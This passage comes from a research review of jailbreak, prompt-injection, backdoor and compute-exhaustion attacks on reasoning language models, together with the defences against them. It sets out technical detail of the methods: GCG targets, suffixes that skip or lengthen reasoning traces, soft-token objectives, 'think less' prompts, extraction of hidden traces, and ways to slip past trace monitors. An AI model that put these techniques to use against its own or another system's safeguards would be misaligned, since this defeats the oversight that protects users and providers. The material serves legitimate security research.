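Half of the successful attacks on TARS came from the 31% of outputs without an end marker. For the supervised model, nine in ten came from outputs that had the marker and a harmful answer after it. TARS left out the marker much more often than the supervised model, but when it wrote a final answer, that answer was usually safe. The 92.79% can't be taken as the rate TARS would reach if it always wrote the marker, because the attack affects which outputs lack the marker and may have been weakest on the outputs that have it.

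Under GCG, the supervised model was also safer than the model without reasoning, but under PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, it was less safe. Kim and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can write something harmful in the trace and then give a safe answer, while a model without reasoning writes only one response. That is plausible, but it also means that the models did not face the same test, because in the model without reasoning GCG targeted the text that was graded, while in the reasoning models it targeted text that usually went ungraded.

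Some of the resistance may arise before the trace starts. Kim and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of GCG prompts with those of harmless requests that sound harmful, before the models had written any tokens. TARS separated the two groups more widely than the supervised model, the preference-trained model or the model without reasoning. They measured the separation on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

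### What the scoring rule leaves out

Kim and colleagues graded only the text after the end marker, or the whole output if there was no marker. They wanted a rule that could handle the broken formats GCG produces and treat models with and without reasoning alike. They considered inserting the end marker after a fixed amount of reasoning, but expected this to make the reasoning models safer and preferred the stricter test.

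The rule doesn't quite match what any user would see. If a service hides everything before the end marker and the marker never appears, the user sees nothing, but a harmful output still counts as a successful attack under the rule. For such a service, the attack success rate would be 4.9% (0.6865 × 7.21%) against TARS and 15.9% against the supervised model.

If the user can read the trace, the published figures allow a very wide range of success rates. In 63.7% of all TARS outputs, the end marker appeared and the answer after it was safe. Any of those outputs could have had harmful text in the trace, as the scooter example did, and the rule would have missed it.

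| What counts as a successful attack | TARS | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text after the end marker | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Harmful text anywhere in the output | 10.0% to 73.7% | 17.6% to 93.6% |

The true rates in the last row are probably well below the upper limits, which assume that every ungraded trace was harmful. But the ranges overlap so much that the supervised model could be the safer of the two for a user who reads traces.

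TARS also improved answers more than traces in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scored the two separately on a benchmark of harmful requests, without a suffix attack. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, TARS training raised the answer score from 51.00 to 95.00 and the trace score from 11.00 to 26.88. A low trace score doesn't necessarily mean that the trace contains harmful instructions, because Sun and colleagues also want a trace to identify malicious intent explicitly. Their own method rewards safe traces as well as safe answers. It raised the trace score to only 30.63 at this size, but the score reached 77.92 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

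Other researchers have graded the trace as well as the answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) uses a safety classifier to grade each separately. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), an attack succeeds if the trace or the answer is harmful in any of three responses to the same prompt. If each response had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, allowing three tries would by itself raise the success rate from 10% to 27%.

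### Would a stronger attack change the ranking?

Kim and colleagues concede that more compute or a better target string could strengthen the attack, but say that a stronger attack would hurt the comparison models too.

That seems right for compute, since there is no obvious reason why a longer search would favour one model over another. It is less convincing for the target string. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could try a target that reads like the beginning of a reasoning trace and leads towards a harmful answer. Their attack put a ready-made answer into the trace, and the model could then close the trace and write a different answer. If the trace looked normal, the final answer might be more likely to follow from it. The comparison model without reasoning has no trace to attack in this way, so the improved attack could make TARS less safe and leave that model as safe as before.

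The reply is more plausible for the supervised model because that model does write a trace, but it supports only the ranking of the models. A developer deciding whether TARS is safe enough to release needs the success rate under the stronger attack, since an attack that hurts every model equally would still make TARS less safe.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, later attacked TARS with three methods that don't use gradients. Grading only the final answers, they found success rates of 72% to 95%, compared with 0% for the same kind of request without an attack. The answers' average harm scores were well short of the maximum, at 36% to 56% on a scale where 100% is extremely specific and harmful. The results support the concession, because other attacks succeeded against a model that had resisted GCG.

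These results provide less evidence about the reply, because Chen and colleagues did not attack the models that Kim and colleagues had used for comparison. They ran the same three attacks on SafeChain, a reasoning model that other researchers had made safer by supervised training. Each attack succeeded more often on SafeChain than on TARS, with success rates of 90% to 98% on SafeChain. This fits the prediction that TARS would keep its lead over supervised training, but the two models differ in more than their training method.

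### Later tests with GCG

Later tests of GCG on reasoning models are hard to compare with this one, partly because the target position is often unclear. Tan and colleagues ran the search directly on gpt-oss-20b with the usual compliant phrase as the target, but don't say where the phrase falls relative to the trace. The attack succeeded on 4.0% of general harmful requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code. They suggest that a model's reasoning is less effective for detecting harm in code, and cite this as a limit of TARS-style reasoning. Both rates may be low partly because the search tried only 20,000 candidates (100 at each of 200 steps), less than a tenth as many as Zou and colleagues used.

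*ReasoningGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence that acts while the model is reasoning, keeps GCG's original settings and tests 50 harmful requests. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) describes the attack as a search for the standard compliant phrase. Neither paper mentions the reasoning trace when describing GCG. Standard GCG would put its target at the very start of the output, so both papers probably tested either the same position as Kim and colleagues or the position just before the start marker.

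In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, with and without extra safety training, against GCG prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. This was a transfer attack, so it did not target any position in these models' output.

| Safety training | Attack success rate across six models |
|---|---|
| None added | 26.2% to 52.5% |
| SafeChain | 19.2% to 35.4% |
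| R2D | 0.0% to 17.2% |
| PreSafe, their own method | 0.0% to 6.1% |

It isn't clear how much the suffixes contributed. Without added safety training, the same six models failed to refuse between 26.0% and 67.0% of the plain requests in another benchmark, StrongReject. The requests differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the models might have answered many of the requests counted as GCG successes even without the suffixes. A filter that rejects unusual-looking text also cut the GCG success rate to between 3.0% and 17.2%, without safety training.

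PreSafe trains a model to decide, before it writes any reasoning, whether to refuse. The natural adaptive test of this defence would be a GCG search on the trained model that targets the start of the trace, because the model makes its decision at that point. The transfer attack cannot replace this test.

In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that make gpt-oss-20b skip the reasoning and begin its output with the marker that opens the final answer. The attack succeeded on 67% to 75% of requests across five benchmarks. Tan and colleagues reported much lower rates on the same model, but they used a different judge and possibly a smaller search, so the target position can't explain the whole difference. The difference still strongly suggests that a low success rate with the usual compliant phrase as the target is poor evidence of how well a reasoning model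 would resist an attack with a target chosen for that model.

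## Experiments that cut the reasoning short or prolong it

An attacker can also target the length of the reasoning trace instead of its content. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen and colleagues made gpt-oss-20b skip its reasoning. Two other studies from 2025 looked at this kind of control in more detail, one with suffixes that remove the trace and the other with suffixes that make it several times longer. Both used mathematics problems instead of harmful requests, so they show that a suffix can control the length of the reasoning but don't demonstrate a jailbreak.

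### Why an empty trace ends the reasoning

Asking a reasoning model not to reason mostly fails. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to answer without thinking, but four of their five models still reasoned every time. The fifth, Marco-o1, skipped its reasoning in 56.2% of cases. Zhu and colleagues instead planted a backdoor, fine-tuning each model on a few hundred examples so that a trigger phrase switched its reasoning off. This requires control over the model's training, whereas Zaremba and colleagues' "think less" attack tries to reduce reasoning through the prompt alone.

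In *To Think or Not to Think*, the same group found a way to skip the reasoning without any training. In a reasoning model's training data, a final answer follows the end-of-thinking marker, and the model has no separate record of whether any reasoning took place. If the start-of-thinking and end-of-thinking markers appear with nothing between them, the most likely continuation is therefore still an answer. The group calls this the unthinking vulnerability and compares it to the compliant opening phrases of older jailbreaks.

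The first test of the idea used an edited chat template instead of a suffix. The chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, and the edited version ended with an empty trace. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, seven open models skipped their reasoning at least 90% of the time. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 80%.

### Suffixes that remove the trace

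A user can't normally edit the template, so the group used GCG to find suffixes with the same effect. The target string was the two thinking markers with nothing between them. They searched for a separate ten-token suffix for each problem, using at most 512 steps. They counted an attack as successful if the model skipped its reasoning, regardless of its answer.

The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The paper gives the loss of accuracy as a relative change, which the last column converts into a score.

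| Model | Reasoning skipped | Search steps | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 100% | 8 | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 97.0% | 34 | 93.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 14B | 99.0% | 55 | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | 94.2% | 170 | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Light-R1, 7B | 100% | 24 | 91.6% | 62.0% |
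| Marco-o1, 7B | 91.4% | 153 | 72.0% | 43.0% |
| Open-R1, 7B | 86.2% | 103 | 90.2% | 36.9% |
| QwQ, 32B | 100% | 20 | 95.2% | 47.6% |

Among the distillations, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, the larger ones took more steps to attack. Size isn't the only factor, though, because QwQ has 32 billion parameters and took 20 steps, while Marco-o1 has 7 billion and took 153. The paper calls the step counts minimums but gives the first one as 7.98, so they are evidently averages.

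Each search tried about 4,000 candidates (eight steps of 512), compared with a quarter of a million in Zou and colleagues' standard search, and finding a suffix for the smallest model took about 30 seconds. One likely reason the searches could be so short is that these models nearly always begin with the start marker anyway, so the suffix mainly has to make one more token likely. Another is that a jailbreak suffix has to overcome safety training, whereas these models probably had little or no training against an empty trace.

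Accuracy fell further on the harder AIME problems. The 32B distillation's score dropped from 69.3% to about 27%.

The attacker can reuse one suffix across problems. When the group optimised a suffix on ten MATH-500 problems and tested it on the other 490, it worked on 98.0% of them with the 1.5B distillation and 91.6% with the 32B one. On AIME, the rates were 96.7% and 83.3%.

Suffixes also transferred between models. Those found on the 1.5B and 7B distillations made the 14B version skip its reasoning on 90.4% of MATH-500 problems and the 32B version on 75.2%. But these models are closely related and use the same markers, and the method generates many candidate suffixes to raise the chance that one works, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to an unrelated model. The attack requires knowing the markers, so the group could not apply it to closed models such as OpenAI's o1.

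### Defences against an empty trace

A week after releasing R1, DeepSeek changed the template so that the software writes the start marker and the model has to begin inside a trace. The group adapted by targeting only the end marker. On the 1.5B distillation, the attack still succeeded every time, and the average search grew only from 8.0 to 10.2 steps.

They also tried retraining the model to recover when its reasoning is skipped. In the added training examples, the response starts with an empty reasoning trace and part of an answer, breaks off, and then reasons properly. On the 1.5B distillation, this cut the success rate from 100% to 76.8% for suffixes and to 71.2% for the edited template. It hardly affected the backdoor, which still worked 98.2% of the time. The paper doesn't report a new suffix search on the retrained model. If the 76.8% comes from suffixes found before the retraining,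 a new search would probably succeed more often.

Random changes to the prompt worked much better. SmoothLLM, which predates reasoning models, makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each and combines the results. With ten copies and extra characters inserted at a rate of 5%, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 14.2% on the 1.5B distillation and from 97.0% to 4.0% on the 7B one. Overwriting a single block of characters protected the smaller model much less, leaving the success rate at 73.0% or more.

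The paper calls SmoothLLM's effect moderate, which seems too harsh for the insertion results. It also objects that generating ten long outputs per request takes too much compute, but for this particular attack, a defender could stop each output after a few tokens, which is enough to show whether the model has started to reason. A more serious problem is that the attack was not adaptive, because nobody searched for suffixes that survive random changes. The paper applies the word "adaptive" to the defence, on the grounds that the defender knows about the attack.

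### A target of 3,000 tokens

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, set out to make models reason for longer while still answering correctly. The extra computation costs the provider money and slows the service for other users. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this attack with others that exploit overthinking, including backdoors and distracting material in documents the model retrieves.

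No short phrase reliably leads to long reasoning, so Si and colleagues used long outputs as targets. They refined a prompt with an automatic tool until the model produced long solutions, then took up to 3,000 tokens of each solution as the target string. This is a fixed-trace objective, and the suffix has little influence on most of those tokens.

Their first loss term, priority cross-entropy, keeps only the tokens that depend most on the prompt. With x for the original prompt and t₁, t₂ and so on for the target, the importance of a token is

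Sᵢ = log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The paper's formula reverses these two terms, but its explanation requires the order used here. Suppose a request asks how many eggs fill three boxes of twelve, and the target includes "the total is 36". The model might give "is" a probability of 0.80 with the request and 0.78 without it, for a score of 0.03. For "36", the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.01, for a score of 4.50. The program ranks all the tokens by score and keeps the top 1%, which is at most 30 tokens from a 3,000-token target.

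This makes the search more effective but doesn't reduce the computation for each trial, because the model still has to process the whole target to compute the probabilities of the 30 tokens. Si and colleagues ran 1,000 steps per suffix. Assuming 64 trials per step, a model with 8 billion parameters and a full 3,000-token target, the search would take about 8.5 hours on the processor assumed in the earlier calculation.

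The second term, excessive reasoning loss, rewards suffixes that raise the probability, at every position in the output, of words that tend to open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The program finds these words by counting the words that begin sentences in the long solutions.

The third term, delayed termination loss, penalises the probability of ending the reasoning trace or the answer at any position. GCG minimises a weighted sum of the three terms. The unthinking attack instead raises the probability of the end marker at the start of the output.

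### Longer traces and better answers

Si and colleagues tested ten-token suffixes on two distillations of DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion). They used 50 roughly school-level problems from each of two sets, GSM8K and ORCA. In the results below, the models always picked the most likely next token.

| Model and problems | Trace, in tokens | Whole output, in tokens | Accuracy |
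|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 839 → 2,074 | 70% → 92% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 479 → 1,724 | 82% → 88% |
| Llama, ORCA | 344 → 1,575 | 603 → 1,743 | 82% → 80% |
| Qwen, ORCA | 379 → 1,459 | 626 → 1,624 | 86% → 88% |

On GSM8K, random ten-token suffixes had little effect on trace length (496 tokens for Llama and 167 for Qwen), so the increase there came from the search.

The largest increase in trace length was ninefold, for Qwen on GSM8K. The whole output was only 3.6 times as long because the answers became shorter. Response time rose by the same factor, from 11.9 to 42.4 seconds.

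Accuracy didn't fall, and for Llama on GSM8K it rose by 22 percentage points, or 11 problems out of 50. Some of that gain could be chance, but it suggests that the model had been reasoning too little on these problems and that part of the "excessive" reasoning was useful. Because accuracy didn't fall, someone who checked only the answers would not notice the attack.

Further tests on Llama and GSM8K show what each loss term adds. The first term alone gave traces of about 660 tokens when it counted every target token, and 1,100 when it counted only the top 1%. From there, adding only the term for words like "Wait" raised the length to 1,169, adding only the term that discourages ending raised it to 1,447, and adding both raised it to 1,914. When the model sampled its tokens at random instead, adding only the "Wait" term did not lengthen the traces, but all three terms together still gave the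 longest ones.

Si and colleagues also tried the GSM8K suffixes on four larger models through commercial services. The table gives the average trace length in tokens.

| Target model | Normal | With suffixes from Qwen | With suffixes from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 205 | 591 | 428 |
| o3-mini | 247 | 645 | 446 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,071 | 1,295 | 997 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,912 | 2,489 | 1,761 |

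The suffixes from Qwen nearly tripled the length of o1-mini's reasoning but lengthened R1's by only about a fifth. Those from Llama slightly shortened the reasoning of R1 and QwQ. Si and colleagues suggest that a suffix transfers better between models that divide text into tokens the same way. This may be part of the explanation but probably isn't all of it, because the Qwen suffixes also did better on both OpenAI models. All four target models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

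### What happens to safety when the reasoning disappears

Some defences, such as TARS, depend on the model reasoning about whether a request is harmful. If a suffix removes that reasoning, the model is only as safe as it is when it answers immediately, and that varies greatly between models.

*SafeChain* (2025) found that forcing models in the R1 family to start with an empty trace made them safer on harmful requests, and that this worked better than any other training-free method tested. The suggested explanation is that a model with no trace can't write unsafe reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* includes the empty trace among the existing defences it compares with its own.

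The opposite happened with gpt-oss-20b. Chen and colleagues got harmful answers to most requests when the model skipped its reasoning, although they note that some other models can still refuse without reasoning.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules before answering, so removing the trace removes much of the protection. The R1 models' reasoning often led them towards harmful answers, so they gave safer answers without it. The experiments also differ in method: *SafeChain* inserted the empty trace directly, whereas a suffix that produces an empty trace could also weaken the model's refusals.

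*To Think or Not to Think* uses the vulnerability as a defence. A second model reads the trace every 200 tokens and inserts the end marker if the reasoning looks risky. On HarmBench requests, this cut the share of harmful responses from 86% to 10% for the 1.5B distillation and from 46% to 4% for the 32B one. The monitor also screened the request before reasoning began, which could have accounted for much of the drop. But in another test on the 1.5B model, the monitor checked only the trace, and 1.6% of responses were harmful, compared with 81.5% for the unprotected model on the same benchmark.

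An attack's success may depend most on whether its suffix controls the first part of the trace. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), models often decide early in their reasoning whether to refuse. If so, cutting off a trace after the first few hundred tokens would often leave the decision unchanged, while removing the whole trace would remove the stage where the model decides.

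None of these studies tested whether prolonging the trace makes harmful answers more likely. Si and colleagues' losses don't favour harmful content, and extra reasoning could just as well give the model more chances to detect a problem. But a defender should still decide what happens when the trace reaches the thinking budget. If the software forces an answer at that point, the model may not have finished checking the request.

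### Trace length as a warning sign

Software that separates the trace from the answer can easily detect an empty trace, withhold the answer and try again. This works only if the service expects every response to include reasoning, and an attacker could adapt by targeting a trace of a few harmless words. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoor attacks, points out that defences which inspect the trace have nothing to work on when the model skips it, but this applies only to defences that inspect the trace's contents.

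Abnormally long traces are harder to identify, because hard problems need long traces too. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-32B produced about 1,400 tokens for simple factual questions and 12,700 for AIME problems. Any fixed limit that allows the AIME outputs would also allow an attack that produces a 1,900-token trace. A trace's length is suspicious only relative to the request, for example when the trace for a school-level problem is three times as long as those for similar problems.

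A hard limit on output length can still reduce the share of computing time that malicious requests use. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, these requests made up 10% of traffic and used 64.3% of the computing time when the limit was about 32,000 tokens, and 27.4% when it was about 4,000. But the lower limit would cut off the average AIME solution less than a third of the way through.

A defender can also examine the prompt before the model starts to reason. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and gibberish scores high. Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with a GPT-4o judge that looked for attempts to cause excessive reasoning. The combination flagged every prompt from two older attacks and none of the ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues didn't run the filter on Si and colleagues' suffixes, but they describe the suffixes as gibberish that such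 filters would easily catch.

Attackers can avoid gibberish, though. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles in ordinary English that cause very long reasoning. Prompts from one version produced outputs averaging 19,700 tokens, and the same filter and judge together flagged 0.2% of those prompts.

A provider with access to the model's internals can also classify outputs using attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention went to the prompt and how much to the model's own output, and whether the model treated the same words alike in both places. A small classifier used these measurements to sort outputs into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless loops. Its accuracy averaged 89.8% across five models.

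The warning often came early. In one attack, the classifier's estimated probability of excessive reflection or looping passed 50% after 75 tokens, and the model began to repeat itself after about 990. With an 80% threshold, the alarm came after the repetition had begun. These timings cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often a 50% threshold would interrupt useful reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the attention patterns instead of stopping the model, the average rate of endless loops fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, and accuracy on ordinary problems did not fall overall.

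They didn't test the classifier on Si and colleagues' suffixes, which would be a difficult case. Those suffixes made traces longer without making answers worse, so a detector that looks for useless reasoning might classify much of the extra reasoning as useful reflection. They also didn't test suffixes optimised to keep the attention patterns normal, which an attacker with white-box access could try to produce by adding a term to the loss.

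## Attacks optimised through a whole trace, and the effect of longer thinking

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI published what appears to be the first direct test of a gradient attack designed to make a model give a chosen answer after a full reasoning trace. They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how long the models thought. Longer thinking made most of their attacks less successful, but an attacker with enough optimised vectors still succeeded. Other researchers have since tested whether the benefit extends to other models, to traces the attacker can read and to stronger attacks, with mixed results.

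### Training vectors to change the answer

The gradient attack used mathematics problems instead of harmful requests. Each prompt told the model to ignore any text between two tags, and the attacker controlled only that text. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or 7 times the correct answer, so it was always clear whether an attack had succeeded.

Zaremba and colleagues put soft tokens between the tags and optimised them in four steps:

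1. They split the problems into a training set and a test set.
2. They had the model solve the training problems at several levels of thinking time, and kept the traces.
3. They put the attacker's answer after each trace, and used gradient descent to find vectors that made the trace and that answer as likely as possible.
4. They inserted the finished vectors into the test problems, let the model reason afresh, and counted how often it gave the attacker's answer.

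With v for the vectors, and xᵢ, zᵢ and yᵢ for the prompt, the stored trace and the attacker's answer in problem i, the third step maximises

Σᵢ [ log p(zᵢ | xᵢ, v) + log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, zᵢ, v) ]

This is the fixed-trace objective, summed over many problems. Testing on new problems matters because the vectors are optimised to succeed only after the stored traces. Vectors that worked only after those traces would fail once the model wrote its own.

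The model generated the stored traces itself, so the first term rewards vectors that leave the reasoning unchanged. The second rewards a switch to the wrong answer at the end. In one successful attack, the model was asked for the smallest positive integer b for which x² + bx + 2008 factors into two brackets with integer coefficients. It listed the factor pairs of 2008, correctly arrived at 259, wrote a reminder to ignore the text between the tags, and then answered 42. A monitor checking the trace for faulty reasoning would have found almost nothing wrong.

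Kim and colleagues saw a different kind of failure, in which the attack changed the start of the trace and the model often recovered before its answer. Here the trace stayed sound but the answer changed. It isn't clear that the same would happen with a harmful request, because Zaremba and colleagues report soft-token results only for mathematics, and a trace that ends in a decision to refuse may be harder to override than one that ends in a sum.

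### Vectors a thousand times too long

During optimisation, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the norm (length) of a normal token's embedding. With several such vectors, the success rate soon came close to 100%. Zaremba and colleagues therefore added a capped version that shrank the vectors back to the average length of a real embedding every few steps. They were less confident that this version was as strong as it could be, because the repeated shrinking makes optimisation harder.

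The capped vectors disturbed the trace more. In one example, the model kept rereading the text between the tags and got a different meaningless string each time. It then multiplied 86 by 72 correctly, so the attack failed.

A real user can enter only text, not vectors, even capped ones. A single capped vector that the researchers examined lay relatively far from the embeddings of real tokens. An attack with soft tokens sets an upper limit on what text can achieve only for the same number of positions, and only if the optimiser finds the best vectors. Some of these experiments used one or two vectors, while a user can type thousands of tokens.

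Longer thinking helped the model in nearly every combination of problem and goal. The model did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. On multiplication problems where the attacker wanted the correct answer plus 1, attacks with enough capped vectors still worked well at the longest thinking times tested.

The attack may also have become weaker as the traces grew. With a long trace, most of the fixed-trace loss comes from the trace, so the optimisation puts less weight on the answer. A falling success rate could therefore mean that the model resisted better, that the search had a worse objective, or both. An attack that sampled new traces throughout the search would help separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

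### Clear rules and ambiguous requests

Zaremba and colleagues also ran attacks that need no gradients. One was the many-shot attack, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the attack working and relies on the model to follow the pattern. On the mathematics problems, longer prompts made this attack stronger, but at any given prompt length the success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew.

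When the attacker wanted the model to give 7 times the correct answer, the attack's success rate rose with a little more thinking before it fell. This is probably because a model that barely reasons can't work out the correct answer, so it can't multiply it by 7 either.

In another method, a language model wrote attacks, read descriptions of how the target responded, and tried again up to 25 times. Longer thinking helped the target resist on mathematics problems but hardly at all on harmful requests, where the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking.

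The researchers blame the grading for this. One of the attacking model's first strategies was to remove the malicious intent from a request, for example by asking for an educational comparison of privacy tools. The automatic grader could then count an answer as help with the original request even though it complied with OpenAI's policy. The researchers call such tasks ambiguous, and say that longer thinking helps when the rule is clear.

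The explanation is plausible, since much of the information has legitimate uses. But almost any failure on harmful requests can be explained away as ambiguity, and an attacker who gets useful information won't care whether the policy allowed it. Better support comes from a test with 35 published jailbreaks and 60 requests that the researchers had selected as clear violations. Judged by the worst tenth of its responses to each request, the model became safer almost steadily as thinking time increased. So longer thinking can help with harmful requests, at least when the violation is clear and the attack doesn't adapt.

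The result was similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. The researchers added instructions to a web page that the model needed in order to answer a question, and tried to make it output a particular word. In most settings, enough thinking time reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

They list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack: it must tell instructions from data, rules must exist, it must know them, and it must apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that longer thinking helps only with the last, and only in part.

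### Forty human testers

Forty experienced testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. At each level, they continued until they had 20 successful prompts. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
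| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest (22.6 against 11.0), with little change in between. Twenty successes per level is a small sample. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the gap would be about two standard errors, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain.

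The bottom row is harder to interpret because each level had a different set of 80 prompts. Those at the lowest level had all succeeded against a model with more time to think, and those at the highest level against a model with less. If prompts that succeed against longer thinking are stronger in general, some of the fall from 36% to 19% comes from the difference in prompts rather than from the model.

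Having to make twice as many attempts is a modest obstacle for a person and a trivial one for a program. The effect is also much smaller than the fall towards zero on mathematics problems. This is further evidence that results from clear, artificial rules don't fully carry over to real policies.

### Thinking less and thinking too much

If thinking protects a model, an attacker can try to prevent it. The "think less" attack combined 64 examples of successful attacks with a prompt found through human testing. It often worked better than a similar many-shot attack without that prompt, especially against o1-mini, which cut its reasoning much more than o1-preview did. Gradient-optimised suffixes can also suppress reasoning, as described in the previous section. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can flag an unusually short trace.

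They also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases they did not work this way, and the capped soft tokens sometimes lengthened the reasoning.

At every thinking level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the failures, because confusing prompts could produce both long traces and wrong answers. Requesting more thinking was still associated with better robustness on average, unlike a trace that happened to run long.

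### Twelve open models

OpenAI did not say exactly how it lengthened the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a method that anyone can repeat on an open model. It set a thinking budget, the number of tokens the model must spend on its trace. If the model reached the budget, the software closed the trace and asked for the final answer. If the model began to end its trace early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

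They tested 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, at budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When they judged only the final answer, the effect of a larger budget depended on the threat:

- **Prompt injection.** The model had to carry out a task on some text and ignore an unrelated question inside it. QwQ-32B ignored the question about 35% of the time with 100 tokens and 75% with 16,000.
- **Prompt extraction.** The user tried to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest.
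- **Harmful requests.** Refusals hardly changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of requests at every budget.

In the two tests where more thinking helped, the prompt stated the rule, for example by telling the model not to follow instructions in the data. The harmful requests came with no such rule. This fits the idea that longer thinking helps a model apply a rule it has been given, and it suggests that ambiguity isn't the only reason harmful requests are different. If a model never learned a usable rule about them, thinking longer can't help it apply one.

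None of these attacks was adaptive. Wu and colleagues used fixed prompts from existing benchmarks and acknowledge that attacks designed to target the reasoning could do more damage. Their results therefore extend the OpenAI findings to more models but not to stronger attackers.

### When the trace counts

When the researchers judged the trace instead of the answer, the effect reversed and longer thinking made the models less robust. For a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of thinking to below 20% with 16,000. The same model lost about 60 percentage points on prompt extraction, and the models lost between 20 and 40 points on harmful requests.

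A short probability argument explains the direction of this result. Suppose that some tokens are malicious, such as a secret key or a word that violates a policy, and let E(L) be the event that at least one of them appears in the first L tokens of the trace. A trace with a malicious token in its first 100 tokens also has one in its first 101, so the probability of E(L) can never fall as L grows. Wu and colleagues then assume that each token has at least some minimum risk p* of being malicious, whatever came before it. The chance of avoiding malicious tokens throughout is then at most (1 − p*) multiplied by itself L times, which gives

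P(E(L)) ≥ 1 − (1 − p*)^L

For any p* above zero, the right-hand side approaches 1 as the trace gets longer. How quickly it does so depends entirely on p*.

| Minimum risk per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 79.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A language model gives every token some probability, so the risk at each token has a minimum above zero unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. But that minimum may be far too small to matter. The risk could also fall during the trace, for instance once the model has decided to refuse. If the risk at each token started at 0.2% and shrank by a hundredth of its value with every token, the total could never exceed 20%, however long the trace. The argument therefore proves that a longer exposed trace is no safer than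 its opening, but only the experiments show that it is much more dangerous.

The experiments probably exaggerate the change somewhat. A model with only 100 tokens may not have reached the injected question, so its trace looks safe because it is short. At the other extreme, adding "Wait" makes a model continue past the point where it would normally stop, and it may then write things it would have left out.

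The practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues consider the result least worrying for prompt injection, because the attacker usually needs to change the final output, and a model may answer the injected question in its trace but leave that out of its final answer. A leaked password or detailed instructions for causing harm do damage wherever they appear. This affects which part of the output to target, because an attacker who wants such content and can read the trace doesn't need to control the answer.

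Hiding the trace removes only part of the risk. Some reasoning models call external tools while reasoning, so a malicious instruction can take effect before the model answers. To simulate this, Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call tools while reasoning. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning, avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the test shows only what they would have attempted. Users can also extract hidden traces. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

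### Does a model need some robustness first?

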